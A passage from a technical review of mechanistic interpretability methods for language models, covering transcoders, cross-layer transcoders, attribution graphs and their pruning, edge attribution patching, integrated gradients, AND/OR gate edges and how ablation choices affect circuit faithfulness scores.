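Small units can also reveal that one behaviour has several causes. Marks and colleagues automatically grouped texts on which the model seemed to be doing the same thing, and found a circuit for each group. In one group, the model continued a numbered sequence, such as predicting "4" after "A3 … A". Its circuit combined general features for counting upwards with narrower features that recognise a repeated pattern like "A3 … A".

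### From representations to computations

An SAE describes the information in the model's activations at one point, but not how the model computed it. Suppose one SAE finds features in the input to an MLP layer, and another finds features in the output. To learn how an input feature affects an output feature, a researcher has to trace the effect through the MLP itself. Each feature typically involves a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

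Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain the problem with an example. Patching on one prompt might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a certain feature after the MLP. That wouldn't show whether English surnames also activate it, or whether Polish surnames have no effect on some prompts. Averaging over many inputs loses the information about any particular one.

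Their solution is to replace the MLP with a transcoder, which has almost the same equations as an SAE but a different target:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ |z_i|

The vector x is now the MLP's input, and the transcoder is trained to predict the MLP's output. Each feature reads from the residual stream through its row of W_enc and writes to it through its column of W_dec. Each feature is therefore a step in a computation that can replace the MLP's, and part of the link between two features in different layers depends only on the weights.

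The weights can also help to identify a feature. Without looking at any text, Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied one feature's encoder vector by the embedding of every token in GPT-2 small's vocabulary to see which tokens would activate it most. The top five were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature seems to detect the endings of European surnames, mainly Polish ones.

Transcoder features were no harder to understand than SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features of each kind from Pythia-410M without knowing which were which, and could interpret 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the SAE's. They also replaced one MLP layer's output with the transcoder's or the SAE's approximation of it in three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. With the same number of active features, transcoders preserved the models' predictions at least as well as SAEs.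 The comparison may slightly favour transcoders, because the researchers tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used it for both.

### Cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder for one layer can only write to that layer's output. If a model strengthens the same piece of information in layer after layer, each layer's transcoder needs its own feature for it, and a circuit will contain a long chain of near-duplicates. The cross-layer transcoder of Ameisen and colleagues avoids this by letting a feature write to the output of its own layer's MLP and all later ones:

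a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ W_dec^(k→ℓ) a^k, summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ

loss = Σ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ · a_i^ℓ)

In the first line, x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ and a^ℓ contains the activations of that layer's features. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In the second line, ŷ^ℓ is the predicted output of the MLP in layer ℓ. Features from every layer up to and including ℓ contribute to it, with a separate decoder matrix for each layer.

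The loss sums the squared errors over all layers, where y^ℓ is the true MLP output, and adds a penalty for each feature i in each layer. The penalty depends on the feature's activation multiplied by the length of its concatenated decoder vectors, so the CLT can't lower it by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder vectors to compensate. Tanh levels off at 1, and c controls how quickly. A strongly active feature therefore adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, which makes the penalty closer to a count of active features than the simple sum of activations in an SAE.

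Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs for a small 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model then in commercial use. The largest CLTs had 10 million features for the small model and 30 million for Haiku. The small model's CLT averaged 88 active features per token and had a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5 per cent. Haiku's averaged 235 active features per token and had an error of 21.7 per cent.

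They then replaced all of the small model's MLPs with its CLT. The resulting replacement model had the same most probable next token as the original on 50 per cent of the test prompts. The researchers used only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80 per cent confident, which left out easy cases. One reason the two models differ is that errors build up, because each layer of the replacement model receives input that the approximations in earlier layers have already altered.

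To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement model. They add back whatever the CLT missed at each layer and token as a fixed error node, and freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors. These corrections force the outputs to match the original model's exactly, so the match is not evidence of mechanistic faithfulness. To test for faithfulness, they perturbed both models in the same way and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions, and the differences grew considerably over later layers.

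### How much of a graph the features explain

The error nodes make up for anything the features miss, so researchers need to know how much of the explanation the features provide. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores, which they calculate from a prompt's attribution graph. They first ignore the signs of the edges and rescale each node's incoming edges to sum to 1. A node's influence on the output is then the total strength of all the paths from it to the output.

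*Graph completeness* is the share of each node's input that comes from features or the prompt's tokens instead of error nodes, averaged over the graph with more weight on influential nodes:

graph completeness = Σ I_n c_n / Σ I_n

where I_n is node n's influence on the output and c_n is the share of its input that does not come from error nodes. The *replacement score* is stricter. As *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines it, this score is the fraction of paths from the tokens to the output that pass entirely through features. In Ameisen and colleagues' calculation, each path counts in proportion to its strength.

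For example, Ameisen and colleagues compare a CLT with a set of ordinary per-layer transcoders on a prompt that ends "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". The CLT and the set of transcoders each have 10 million features in total.

| Dictionary | Graph completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

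The CLT and per-layer transcoders score nearly the same on completeness but differ widely on replacement, probably partly because their paths differ in length. If features supplied 80 per cent of the input to every node, a two-step path would keep 64 per cent (0.8²) of its strength free of errors, and a four-step path only 41 per cent. On another prompt, "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. The per-layer graph contained a seven-step chain consisting entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT reduced to features in layer 1.

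Shorter paths are easier to read, but they can hide steps the model takes. In the per-layer graph for this prompt, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and features for the two places then reinforce each other through several layers. The CLT's graph shows none of these steps. If the original model does take them, the CLT has the wrong mechanism even though it gives the right answer.

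Graph completeness comes from adding up edges in a graph, and a perfect graph scores 1, whereas Marks and colleagues measured completeness with an ablation experiment in which a perfect circuit scores 0. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses the version of completeness from the website Neuronpedia, in which only features that the researcher has grouped count toward the score.

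Other teams have since confirmed the advantage of CLTs, although it is modest. In a joint report introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations found that CLTs generally score better than per-layer transcoders even with the same number of parameters, but that per-layer transcoders are "not dramatically worse".

In the same tests, a more accurate dictionary did not always produce a better graph. In GPT-2, adding a linear shortcut from each transcoder's input to its output reduced the reconstruction error but did not improve the replacement score. Training the transcoders further to match the model's final predictions reduced the divergence from those predictions (from 0.33 to 0.20), but the replacement score fell (from 0.723 to 0.705).

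### Error nodes, splitting and absorption

An error node affects other nodes, but the graph can't show what caused it or what it means. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that error nodes defeat the purpose of looking for interpretable circuits, and that some of the error may be impossible to remove. How much this matters depends on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled capital letters to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace which parts of the request had led to the refusal. Lindsey and colleagues report that error nodes block the important paths in many other graphs.

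Features can also be narrower than the concepts people care about, which is called *feature splitting*. Ameisen and colleagues tested for it with twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". A general feature for saying "during" in the CLT should have been active on all twelve, but each feature was active on only some of them. Features in larger CLTs tended to be less general.

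A related fault is *feature absorption*, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general feature should cover. For example, a dictionary with separate features for New York and Los Angeles may also have a feature for American cities that is inactive on those two. Someone who saw this feature respond to Chicago, Boston and Houston would reasonably label it "American cities". But if the model used the fact that New York is an American city, the feature would be missing from the circuit.

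Both faults make circuits harder to compare. Two prompts may involve the same mechanism but activate different features, so their graphs seem to have little in common. A smaller dictionary could reduce splitting but would leave more of the computation in the error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues usually deal with splitting by grouping similar features by hand into a "supernode". In the acronym example, they combined three features that responded to "Digital" in different cases and contexts, because only the initial "D" mattered. The grouping depends on the researcher's judgement and on the prompt.

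Feature labels can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels for arithmetic features exactly, by plotting each feature's activity on every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that they had made numerous mistakes when judging features from ordinary text. For example, they had labeled one feature as representing sums ending in 5, but it detected a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They expect such mistakes to be more common for vaguer concepts, which can't be checked completely. Transcoders may also split a geometric structure in the model's activations into many separate features.

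An independent project shows how these problems can add up. David Udell, writing on the forum LessWrong, tried to use Marks and colleagues' method to explain complete predictions by GPT-2 small. He argued that if a circuit explains a prediction, at least the last feature before the output should make sense. On five prompts, the most influential feature pointed to the model's top prediction only twice. These were a feature for closing brackets after "Copyright (C" and one for "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". For "Good morning starshine, the Earth says", which the model continues with "hello", the top feature promoted computer code.

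Even in the two successful cases, the features further back did not help. Most had no clear meaning, and one promoted casual exclamations. Udell concluded that SAEs trained on separate parts of a model can't be joined into a full explanation, and that features spanning several layers are probably necessary. This is evidence against using SAEs this way, but five prompts in one small model are a narrow test. He also judged each prompt by a single top feature. On "The biggest name in basketball is Michael", that feature promoted the surnames of various Michaels, which is relevant but doesn't single out "Jordan". He did not try a CLT on the same prompts, so his preference for cross-layer features rests on Anthropic's published results.

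### Circuits of neurons compared with circuits of features

These problems would be easier to accept if circuits of neurons were much worse. Marks and colleagues found that about 1,500 neurons accounted for less of a model's behavior than 100 features did, but their "neurons" included individual coordinates of vectors such as an MLP layer's output. The layer's second matrix, the down-projection, has already mixed the neurons together in that output, so the comparison was not only with actual neurons.

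Aryaman Arora, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues repeated the agreement test on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They measured the neurons after the nonlinearity and before the down-projection. They suggest that single neurons are meaningful units there because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. For each of the four sentence types, they used 300 sentence pairs to rank the neurons and 40 other pairs to test the circuit. They also tested public SAEs for the same model and allowed the SAE circuits to include error units.

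Measuring before the down-projection made the circuits about 100 times smaller than circuits made from MLP outputs, though still somewhat larger than the SAE circuits. The researchers closed that gap by estimating each unit's effect with RelP instead of Marks and colleagues' method, which averages gradients over several points and can be noisy in deep models. RelP calculates the gradient on a version of the model whose nonlinear steps have been replaced by linear ones that give the same values on the current input. It needs one backward pass instead of ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and ablation completeness.

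The final ablations used the original model, so the linear version affected only the choice of neurons and could not inflate the scores. Neuron circuits also have no error nodes for the MLPs. The result shows that neurons can give small circuits too, though not that each of the 200 neurons has one meaning. The study does find neurons with understandable roles in a second circuit, for naming state capitals.

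Ameisen and colleagues had reached a less favourable conclusion about neurons. When they kept only the neurons with strong activations, both kinds of transcoder substantially outperformed those neurons on measures including how well the replacement model matched the original. Later work suggests that part of this difference came from how they used the neurons.

### Transcoder features that match single neurons

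In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared the weights of transcoder features with those of individual neurons to see what transcoders learn that neurons don't already provide. They counted each neuron as two units because, in the MLPs of the models they studied, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each sign responds to a different input direction.

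The researchers call a transcoder feature a *neuron feature* if its encoder and decoder both closely match the directions that one neuron reads from and writes to. They usually set the cutoff at a cosine similarity of 0.6 or 0.7. In most of the transcoders, these features formed a distinct cluster, but the cutoff that separates it from the other features varies between 0.6 and 0.9. The number of neuron features therefore depends partly on the cutoff the researchers chose.

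Neuron features were common in all 13 transcoders tested, which came from Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They made up a minority of each dictionary but were active more than ten times as often as other features. They were much rarer in the early layers than in the late layers, where they accounted for over half of all feature activations. In the Gemma models, this share rose from 57.9 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 82.8 per cent at 27 billion.

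Shabalin and Piotrowski then tested whether the other features reflect anything stable in the model by training pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. When each transcoder had about 32,000 features, 9,800 of them had a close match in the other, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. Increasing the dictionary to a million features raised the number of matches to only 22,000, slightly under half of them neuron features, so most features in the larger dictionary depended on the random starting values.

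Another test compared how the transcoder and the original MLP respond to small changes in their input. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, one transcoder scored about 0.3. Its neuron features alone scored the same, and its remaining features alone scored about 0.05. The remaining features helped reproduce the MLP's output but did little to reproduce how the MLP computes it.

Neuron features also appeared in behaviours that earlier researchers had explained using either neurons or transcoders. A previous study had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that match these neurons, and ablating the features' contributions reduced the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent. In such cases, neuron circuits and transcoder circuits describe much the same thing.

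The study also re-examined replacing the full MLP with only its most active neurons. This gave poor predictions at first, as Ameisen and colleagues had found. After the researchers trained a single linear map to correct the neurons' combined output, the predictions were closer to the original model's than those made with transcoders. The transcoders still reconstructed the MLP's output more accurately, which suggests that some of what they capture has little effect on the model's predictions.

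Learned features still have an advantage over neurons for specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases from web text. For each phrase, they took the best unit and checked whether the passage that activated it most contained the phrase. It did for 75.6 per cent of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. The neurons had scored well on a standard test of whether a unit's activity can separate texts with the phrase from texts without it, so a high score on that test does not mean that a unit represents the concept.

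Features can also be more coherent than the neurons they match. At their highest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but they became less coherent when weaker activations were included. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a typical feature that matched a neuron was active about a third as often as that neuron. A transcoder may therefore help by removing a neuron's weaker activations, where unrelated meanings are more likely to appear.

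Some features combine neurons usefully. When the same model translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons in that layer activated, each of which also responded to unrelated things. The transcoder had features that combined two to four neurons and responded specifically to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat this single prompt as preliminary evidence that transcoders can separate concepts that share neurons.

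The experiments mainly used per-layer transcoders, so the results may not carry over to cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). In the two small CLTs examined, the features that wrote most strongly to later layers tended to match individual neurons least. The cross-layer connections, which make the graphs shorter, could fail to correspond to steps in the original model, or these features could capture concepts spread over several layers, which no single neuron would match. For ordinary transcoders, the evidence favours starting with neurons in the later layers and using learned features for early layers or very specific concepts.

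## What makes the connections between units interpretable

A circuit's edges can be unclear even when its units are clearly labeled. In circuits from ACDC or path patching, an edge is the measured effect of an intervention. In attribution graphs, an edge is the amount one unit adds to the sum that forms another unit's input.

### Two kinds of edge

A unit that adds up its inputs and applies ReLU might receive 3 from unit A, 2 from unit B, and a constant bias of −4. The sum, known as the pre-activation, is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, so the unit outputs 1. Without A the sum would be −2, and without B it would be −1. The output would be 0 in both cases, so removing either input lowers the output by 1. The two effects add up to 2, which is twice the output they are meant to explain.

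The linear terms 3, 2 and −4 add up to the pre-activation exactly. We can also use them to predict the results of new experiments. If A's contribution rose to 5, for example, the unit would stay on without B, because 5 − 4 = 1. The two ablation results don't show this, or even that A contributes more than B. Ameisen and colleagues mean linear edges like these when they call edges interpretable, and they note that patching techniques generally do not provide them.

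Linear terms describe a unit's input, not its output, so B's term of 2 does not mean that the output would fall by 2 without B. A researcher still has to intervene on a connection to find out whether the model depends on it.

### Estimating interventions with gradients

Intervening on every edge takes a long time. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges by the count of Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, and testing each one requires a separate run of the model. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, developed it from an earlier method by Neel Nanda. The score of the edge from unit u to unit v is

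score = (z′_u − z_u)ᵀ ∇_v L

Here z_u is u's output on the original prompt and z′_u is its output on a corrupted one. L is a loss, usually the negated performance measure, and ∇_v L is the rate at which the loss changes with v's input. Three passes through the model are enough to score every edge, as with the estimate that Marks and colleagues later used for features. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

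In the ReLU example, the output rises by 1 for every 1 added to the input, as long as the unit is on. EAP applies this rate even past the point where the unit switches off, so it overestimates both effects, predicting that the output will fall by 3 without A and by 2 without B.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov improved the estimate with integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points, much as Marks and colleagues did for features:

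score = (z′_u − z_u)ᵀ · (1/n) Σ ∇_v L(point k), summed over k = 1 to n

Point k lies a fraction k/n of the way from the corrupted prompt's token embeddings to the original's. In their tests, n = 5 was enough. In the ReLU example, raising the two inputs together from zero in five steps gives pre-activations of −3, −2, −1, 0 and 1. The unit is on only at the last step, so the average gradient is one fifth, and the scores are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B.

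| Method | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one input at a time | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Edge attribution patching | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Linear terms, including the bias of −4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The scores from integrated gradients add up to 1, which is the effect of removing both inputs together. EAP gives A and B the same scores as the linear terms do. These scores are correct as contributions to the unit's input but wrong as predictions of how its output will change.

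EAP recovers circuits better than the accuracy of its estimates would suggest. Syed and colleagues tested it on three circuits that people had found by hand, and it did better than ACDC on two of them. But on one of the tasks, completing Python documentation, its scores had a fairly weak match with the real patching effects (R² = 0.27) and overestimated them by about a factor of two. A rough estimate can still be enough to separate important edges from unimportant ones, and they suggest running EAP first and then using ACDC on the edges that remain.

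EAP also fails completely when the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's own predictions. This divergence is at its minimum on the original prompt, so its gradient is zero and every edge gets a score of zero. Integrated gradients avoid this because they use points where the divergence is not at its minimum.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. For subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits had no faithfulness until they contained 1,000 edges, partly because EAP gave a low score to the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer, which the model needs for this task. On every task, circuits found with integrated gradients were at least as faithful as EAP's. But they were sometimes less faithful than circuits chosen by real patching. For indirect object identification, both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of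 about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while real patching soon passed 0.8.

Integrated gradients gave scores that correlated better with real patching effects and agreed with them more often on which few dozen edges matter most. Its estimation errors were not consistently smaller, so they do not explain its advantage.

### When either input is enough

Removing one edge at a time can also miss connections. Suppose a unit's output can't exceed 1, and it receives 1 from A and 1 from B. Removing both inputs drops the output to 0, but removing either one leaves it at 1, so each edge has a measured effect of zero. EAP also gives both edges a score of zero, because the total input of 2 is above the ceiling and a small change in it doesn't affect the output. The linear terms, 1 and 1, show both connections.

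Language models contain this kind of redundancy. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small, which take over when the name movers are gone, are one example. Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, classify the edges into a unit by how they combine:

- In an AND gate, the unit works only if all its inputs are present. The ReLU unit with inputs 3 and 2 is an example.
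- In an OR gate, any one of the inputs is enough, as in the unit with the ceiling.
- In an ADDER gate, each input adds its own share of the effect.

Most circuit discovery methods start from a normal run and corrupt edges, which Chen and colleagues call noising. This detects both edges of an AND gate, because corrupting either one stops the unit from working, but it can miss the edges of an OR gate. The opposite procedure, denoising, starts from a corrupted run and restores edges. Restoring one input of the OR gate brings the output back to 1, so denoising detects it. Restoring one input of the AND gate does nothing, because neither 3 nor 2 alone is enough to overcome the bias of −4.

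Running both noising and denoising lets researchers sort edges by gate type. Chen and colleagues assign an edge to an AND gate if only noising finds it, to an OR gate if only denoising finds it, and to an ADDER gate if both do. They checked this classification on indirect object identification by removing one or two edges into the same unit. For AND gates, removing a second edge made little further difference. For OR gates, removing one edge had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two edges did much more damage than removing one.

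This also explains why some methods return a different circuit on each run. ACDC tests edges in sequence, so it deletes the first edge of an OR gate as unnecessary and then has to keep the second. Which edge survives depends on the order of the search. With 1,000-edge circuits for indirect object identification, combining noising and denoising reduced the average difference between two ACDC runs by about 22 edges. The reduction was about 90 edges for Edge Pruning, a method that learns which edges to keep, and about 5 for EAP, which finds no OR edges.

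In the circuit for names, OR gates almost always combined inputs from heads with the same function, and AND gates usually combined inputs from heads with different functions. A list of edge scores can't show this aspect of how the model is organised.

The sorting isn't exact, though. If one procedure keeps many more edges than the other, some ADDER edges end up in the wrong group, so Chen and colleagues match the sizes of the two circuits. The three categories also leave out other relationships, such as a unit responding to either of two inputs but not both.

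### How the ablation changes the score

An intervention score depends on how the researcher intervened. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that together define an ablation:

| Choice | Common options |
|---|---|
| Size of the units | Layers, heads, neurons or learned features |
| What to replace | A unit's whole output, a single edge, or a path from input to output |
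| Replacement value | Zero, noise, an average, or the value from another prompt |
| Token positions | All positions, or only selected ones |
| Direction | Put corrupted values into a normal run, or normal values into a corrupted run |
| Where to intervene | On the circuit, or on everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

Some of these differences look minor but change what the test measures. One way to test a circuit is to run the normal prompt and corrupt every edge outside the circuit, so that information about the prompt can reach the output only through the circuit. Another is to run a corrupted prompt and restore the circuit's units to their normal values. In both tests, a circuit does well if the result resembles that of the full model. But in the second test, the restored units also send their normal output along edges outside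 the circuit, so a circuit could do well even if it is missing important edges.

The replacement value affects which information counts toward an edge's score. Replacing the edge's value with an average, or with its value on a similar prompt, removes only information that varies across the dataset. If every sentence in the dataset describes someone giving something to someone else, an edge that carries the information "this is about giving" has the same value before and after the replacement. Its score will be zero even if the model needs that information. This can help researchers study how the model chooses a name without explaining how it handles grammar. But a zero score shows only that the edge doesn't distinguish between the prompts being compared.

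The circuit for indirect object identification shows how much such choices can matter. The researchers who found it described connections between particular heads but measured faithfulness by ablating whole heads, which affects every later unit that reads from them. The LessWrong post *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, by Miller and colleagues, reports that this circuit and one for Python documentation are much less faithful than previously thought when tested more precisely. They argue that a set of prompts has no single correct circuit, because the ablation helps define the task the circuit has to perform. This also weakens comparisons like the one between EAP and ACDC, which use the hand-found circuits as the right answer.

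The MIB benchmark deals with part of the problem by fixing the models, datasets and counterfactual prompts, and by scoring methods on a private test set. One part tests how well methods find the important components and connections, and another tests how well they find particular variables inside the model. This makes scores comparable between methods, but they still depend on the kind of intervention the benchmark uses.

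### Building an attribution graph

Attribution graphs avoid the choice of a replacement value because their edges are linear terms. A model's MLP layers, attention weights and normalisation are all nonlinear, so the researcher first has to construct a version of the model in which the connections between units are linear. For a single prompt, the method of Ameisen and colleagues works as follows:

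1. Run the model on the prompt, record its attention weights and normalisation factors, and freeze them at these values. Each attention head then copies information in fixed proportions, which is a linear operation.
2. Replace the output of each MLP layer with the output of the transcoder features, and add an error term for whatever the features missed. This local replacement model now has the same activations and output as the original on this prompt.
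3. Calculate an edge from each active feature s to each later active feature t as A = a_s w_st. Here a_s is the activation of s, and w_st is the combined strength of all the linear routes from s to t.
4. Prune the graph, keeping the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.

For example, suppose a feature has an activation of 4 and reaches a feature at a later token through two attention heads. The first head gives the earlier token an attention weight of 0.8 and passes on the feature at half strength, so it contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The second gives it a weight of 0.1 and passes on the feature at full strength, so it contributes 0.1. These add up to a w_st of 0.5, so the edge has a weight of 4 × 0.5 = 2.

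The graph also has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the most probable next tokens. One backward pass from a node computes all of its incoming edges.

Pruning is necessary because even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues decide what to keep by each node's influence on the output, the same quantity that enters the graph completeness score. If A is the table of rescaled edge weights, the total strength of the paths between each pair of nodes is

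B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The first term covers one-step paths, the second covers two-step paths, and so on. Pruning then keeps the most influential nodes, which together account for about 80 per cent of the total influence on the output. Of the edges between them, it keeps those that account for about 98 per cent of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges.

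How much to prune is a matter of judgement. For a prompt that asks for the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group", the default setting left 55 nodes and a graph completeness of 0.70, while a milder setting left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87. The calculation ignores signs, so a strong inhibiting edge counts as much as a strong exciting one.

### Why the edges are exact only for the replacement

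In the local replacement model, a feature's incoming edges add up exactly to its pre-activation, as the terms 3, 2 and −4 do in the ReLU example. The only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold each feature applies to its own input, so every connection between two features is linear.

Circuits of sparse autoencoder features don't have this property, so researchers have to estimate their edges with gradients. The open-source software *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) uses transcoders because they give more accurate edges. It works on models with up to 14 billion parameters, whereas earlier open-source tools had reached 2 billion.

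If a researcher reduces the activity of a feature in the original model, the MLP neurons may not respond as the transcoder predicts, and the attention weights and normalisation factors can change. The transcoder's error can also change, although the local replacement model treats it as a constant. Ameisen and colleagues compare their construction to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate further away. The graph exactly describes the local replacement model, which agrees with the original on one prompt, so its edges are hypotheses about how the original would respond to a change.

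### Checking the edges against the original model

Ameisen and colleagues tested these hypotheses in the original model. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and measured how much the later features changed. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the influence that the graph assigns to each pair of features was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The graph is a fairly good guide to which effects are larger, but this test doesn't show whether the sizes it assigns are accurate. Influence along all paths also predicted the effect on the output better than the direct edges alone did.

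When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed both models in the same way, the cosine similarity between the effects was about 0.8 after one layer, though as low as 0.6 for some starting layers, and it fell with depth. A path over one or two layers is therefore more reliable than one that runs through the whole model. The effects differed more in size than in direction, and they suspect that the frozen normalisation factors cause much of the error in size. The largest dictionaries did slightly worse, so a more accurate transcoder doesn't necessarily have a more faithful mechanism.

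Some successful checks provide less evidence than they seem to. When researchers freeze the attention weights and inhibit feature A, a feature B with a direct edge from A is nearly certain to respond as the graph predicts, since the experiment repeats the calculation that produced the edge. They learn more by checking whether the effect continues to a feature C and then to the output. Researchers also usually disturb groups of features, try several ranges of layers and report the range with the largest effect. Ameisen and colleagues call this degree of validation "very coarse".

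In a typical example, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues studied Google's 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2. Given "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin", and its graph has Texas features between "Dallas" and the answer. When the researchers multiplied the Texas features by −4 and inserted California features at ten times their normal strength, "Sacramento" became the most probable answer, at 30 per cent, and "Austin" fell from 44 to 9 per cent. This is good evidence that the model represents the state as an intermediate step in finding the capital.

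However, the graph does not show why such large changes were necessary. Setting features to zero often isn't enough to change a prediction. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their experiments capture only part of each mechanism, even when the features have the expected role.

### One edge for several steps

In a graph from a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a single edge can replace a chain of steps because it sums everything that one feature writes before the next feature's layer. The CLT collapsed the seven-step path of Copenhagen features in this way.

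Such chains probably arise because the residual stream tends to grow from layer to layer. Later layers write larger vectors, which obscure older information unless the model keeps amplifying it. If an ordinary transcoder lacks a feature for one link in the chain, the researcher can't trace the chain past that link. A single feature that covers all the layers avoids this problem.

The shorter path may leave out real steps, such as the way Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other in the longer graph. If they also do this in the original model, suppressing the Denmark features in the middle layers should weaken the Copenhagen features in later layers. The CLT's graph wouldn't predict this, because it attributes all the Copenhagen activity to features in layer 1. The graph's edge would still be an exact term in the replacement model's sum.

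Cross-layer features also make interventions harder. If a researcher adds a feature's output at layer 2 and again at layer 3, the model may already carry the first change forward, so the second addition counts it twice. To avoid this, Ameisen and colleagues calculate the altered MLP outputs in advance and hold them at those values up to a chosen layer. Within those layers, however, the fixed values overwrite at least some of the change's later effects.

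### What frozen attention and inactive features hide

A graph with frozen attention can't show why a head attended where it did, which for some prompts is the main thing to explain. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, which shows that the model copied the name, but not why it copied that word rather than another. Research on induction heads had already explained this kind of repetition, so Ameisen and colleagues accept that their result could even count as a step backwards.

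The same problem occurs with multiple-choice questions. The model answers "B" when asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces this answer to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar people suppress "can't answer" features. On a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are off, so they don't appear in the graph. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. This works only if a researcher already has an idea of which comparison to make.

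### Attributing attention to pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain attention. Before the softmax, a head's attention score depends on the residual stream at two positions, the one it attends from (the query) and the one it attends to (the key). If each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

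score = Σ a_i a_j (v_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K v_j) + terms for biases and errors, summed over all i and j

Here i is a feature at the query position, with activation a_i and direction v_i, and j is a feature at the key position, with activation a_j and direction v_j. The part in brackets shows how strongly the head's QK circuit matches the two directions. If it is 0.5 and the activations are 2 and 3, the pair adds 3 to the score. These terms are as exact as the edges of an attribution graph, but each one belongs to two features at once. With 100 active features at each position, a single score has 10,000 such terms.

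Researchers also need to know which attention heads to examine. An ordinary edge in an attribution graph combines every route between two features, and the number of routes grows quickly with the number of layers between them. In a model with 10 heads per layer, information can pass through any head or stay in the residual stream at each layer, so there are 11⁵ = 161,051 routes across five layers. To avoid this problem, Kamath and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between adjacent layers. Each attention route then passes through just one head, and its contribution is easy to calculate.

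With this solution, the edges have to pass through the model's real MLP layers again, so that part of the graph is no longer linear. The graph explains attention better but becomes less reliable for MLPs, where attributions may be hard to interpret or may hold only very close to the original prompt.

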